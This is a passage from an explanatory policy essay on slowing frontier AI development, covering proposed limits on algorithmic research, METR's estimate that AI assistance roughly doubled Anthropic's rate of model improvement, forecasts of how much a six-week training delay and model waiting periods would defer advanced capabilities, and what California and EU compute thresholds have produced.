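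The draft treaty bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people hide training, but exempts work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only methods on an approved list, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as a sign of banned research. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills.

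They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the arithmetic supports their view that a halt of ten years or more would require it. Barnett, also at MIRI, thinks that even restraint beyond a few months would probably require some limits on research, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

There is much less evidence that the limits would work. Nobody has measured what g would be under such a treaty, and the 1.5 used here is a guess at a strong but leaky regime. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are nuclear and chemical weapons, where a government can guard the materials as well as the knowledge, whereas an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

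Some writers would rather limit the computing power that companies use for research than restrict the researchers. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for a hard cap on each company's total research compute, with a progressive tax below it, and against six-month pauses in training runs. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) gives a reason to distrust such pauses, which is that a company's methods keep improving while it waits to train, and this "algorithmic overhang" makes the next model a bigger jump.

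### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence on how quickly AI research is moving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

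METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

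A rough conversion turns this into a value for g. If compute grew fivefold a year in the earlier period and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold. Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so scores rising twice as fast would imply that effective compute grows by 15 squared, or 225-fold, a year. If compute still supplies a factor of five, better methods must supply the other factor of 45. At g = 45, a cap of 10^26 would hold back the 10^28 capability for 1.2 years. If scores rose at 1.4 times the old pace, g would be about 9 and the cap would last 2.1 years. The conversion applies industry-wide growth rates to one company, and an index made of tasks with clear answers may overstate recent progress. The two estimates differ widely, but both are shorter than the 4.2 years at g = 3.

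Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

The formula also treats g as constant, which looks doubtful if AI is doing more of the research each year. If methods improve threefold a year now and the pace doubles annually, the 4.2 years become about 2. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

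Others using similar tools get later dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model but assumes that AI improves slowly at judging whether a promising test result will be useful in practice. Under that assumption, top-expert-level AI arrives in February 2029, 20 months later than the June 2027 date the model gives under the AI Futures assumption.

### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a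 passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its forecasting model and estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The model sets a level of effective compute for each milestone. To find the level for full automation of programming, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extrapolate that speed-up until it matches what a fully automated programmer would give. Effective compute grows through better methods and more computing power, and the model uses a fixed projection of about 180 per cent growth a year for computing power.

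Delaying a training run stops neither of these. Anthropic's researchers keep experimenting with the models and chips they have, and the run starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The company loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the delay. For example, if the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, a six-week delay would lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 days × 0.06).

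The forecast therefore depends on research continuing at full strength and the old model being nearly as useful as the new one. The 2 to 3 days cover only the late training run, and Lifland thinks they are a slight underestimate. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which should slow Anthropic further.

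Another of Amodei's commitments has a larger effect in the model. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and he wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under these waits.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Source |
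|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
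| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period causes more delay than a single late run because it applies to every model, so research always relies on an older assistant. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Every row comes from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are also small compared with the 20-month difference that changing one assumption made in ronbodkin's version.

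### What the thresholds in force have produced

The thresholds in California and the European Union do not delay training, because developers may lawfully train past them. They were meant to produce information, which California's has done only since January 2026. Large developers there must publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can now read what a company counts as a catastrophic capability and how it says it tests for one. European developers send their notices and incident reports to regulators, so the public can read less. In California, incident reporting has been less informative than the published frameworks, because the break-ins of July 2026 did not meet the state's definition of an incident.

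The value of a published assessment depends on how well it is checked. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data, and a reader with only the published text could not have made the same check. California's law does not require such an outside check.

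Anthropic's safety policy also has a trigger that depends on the speed of research instead of the number of operations. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the wording with METR's findings and judged that the company had already met it. Anthropic agreed in an amended filing on 10 November that it had, based on what it expects from future models.

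Twenty days later Anthropic announced its training delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard of safety. No government had the power to order such a delay. Amodei now wants Congress to give the government power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.
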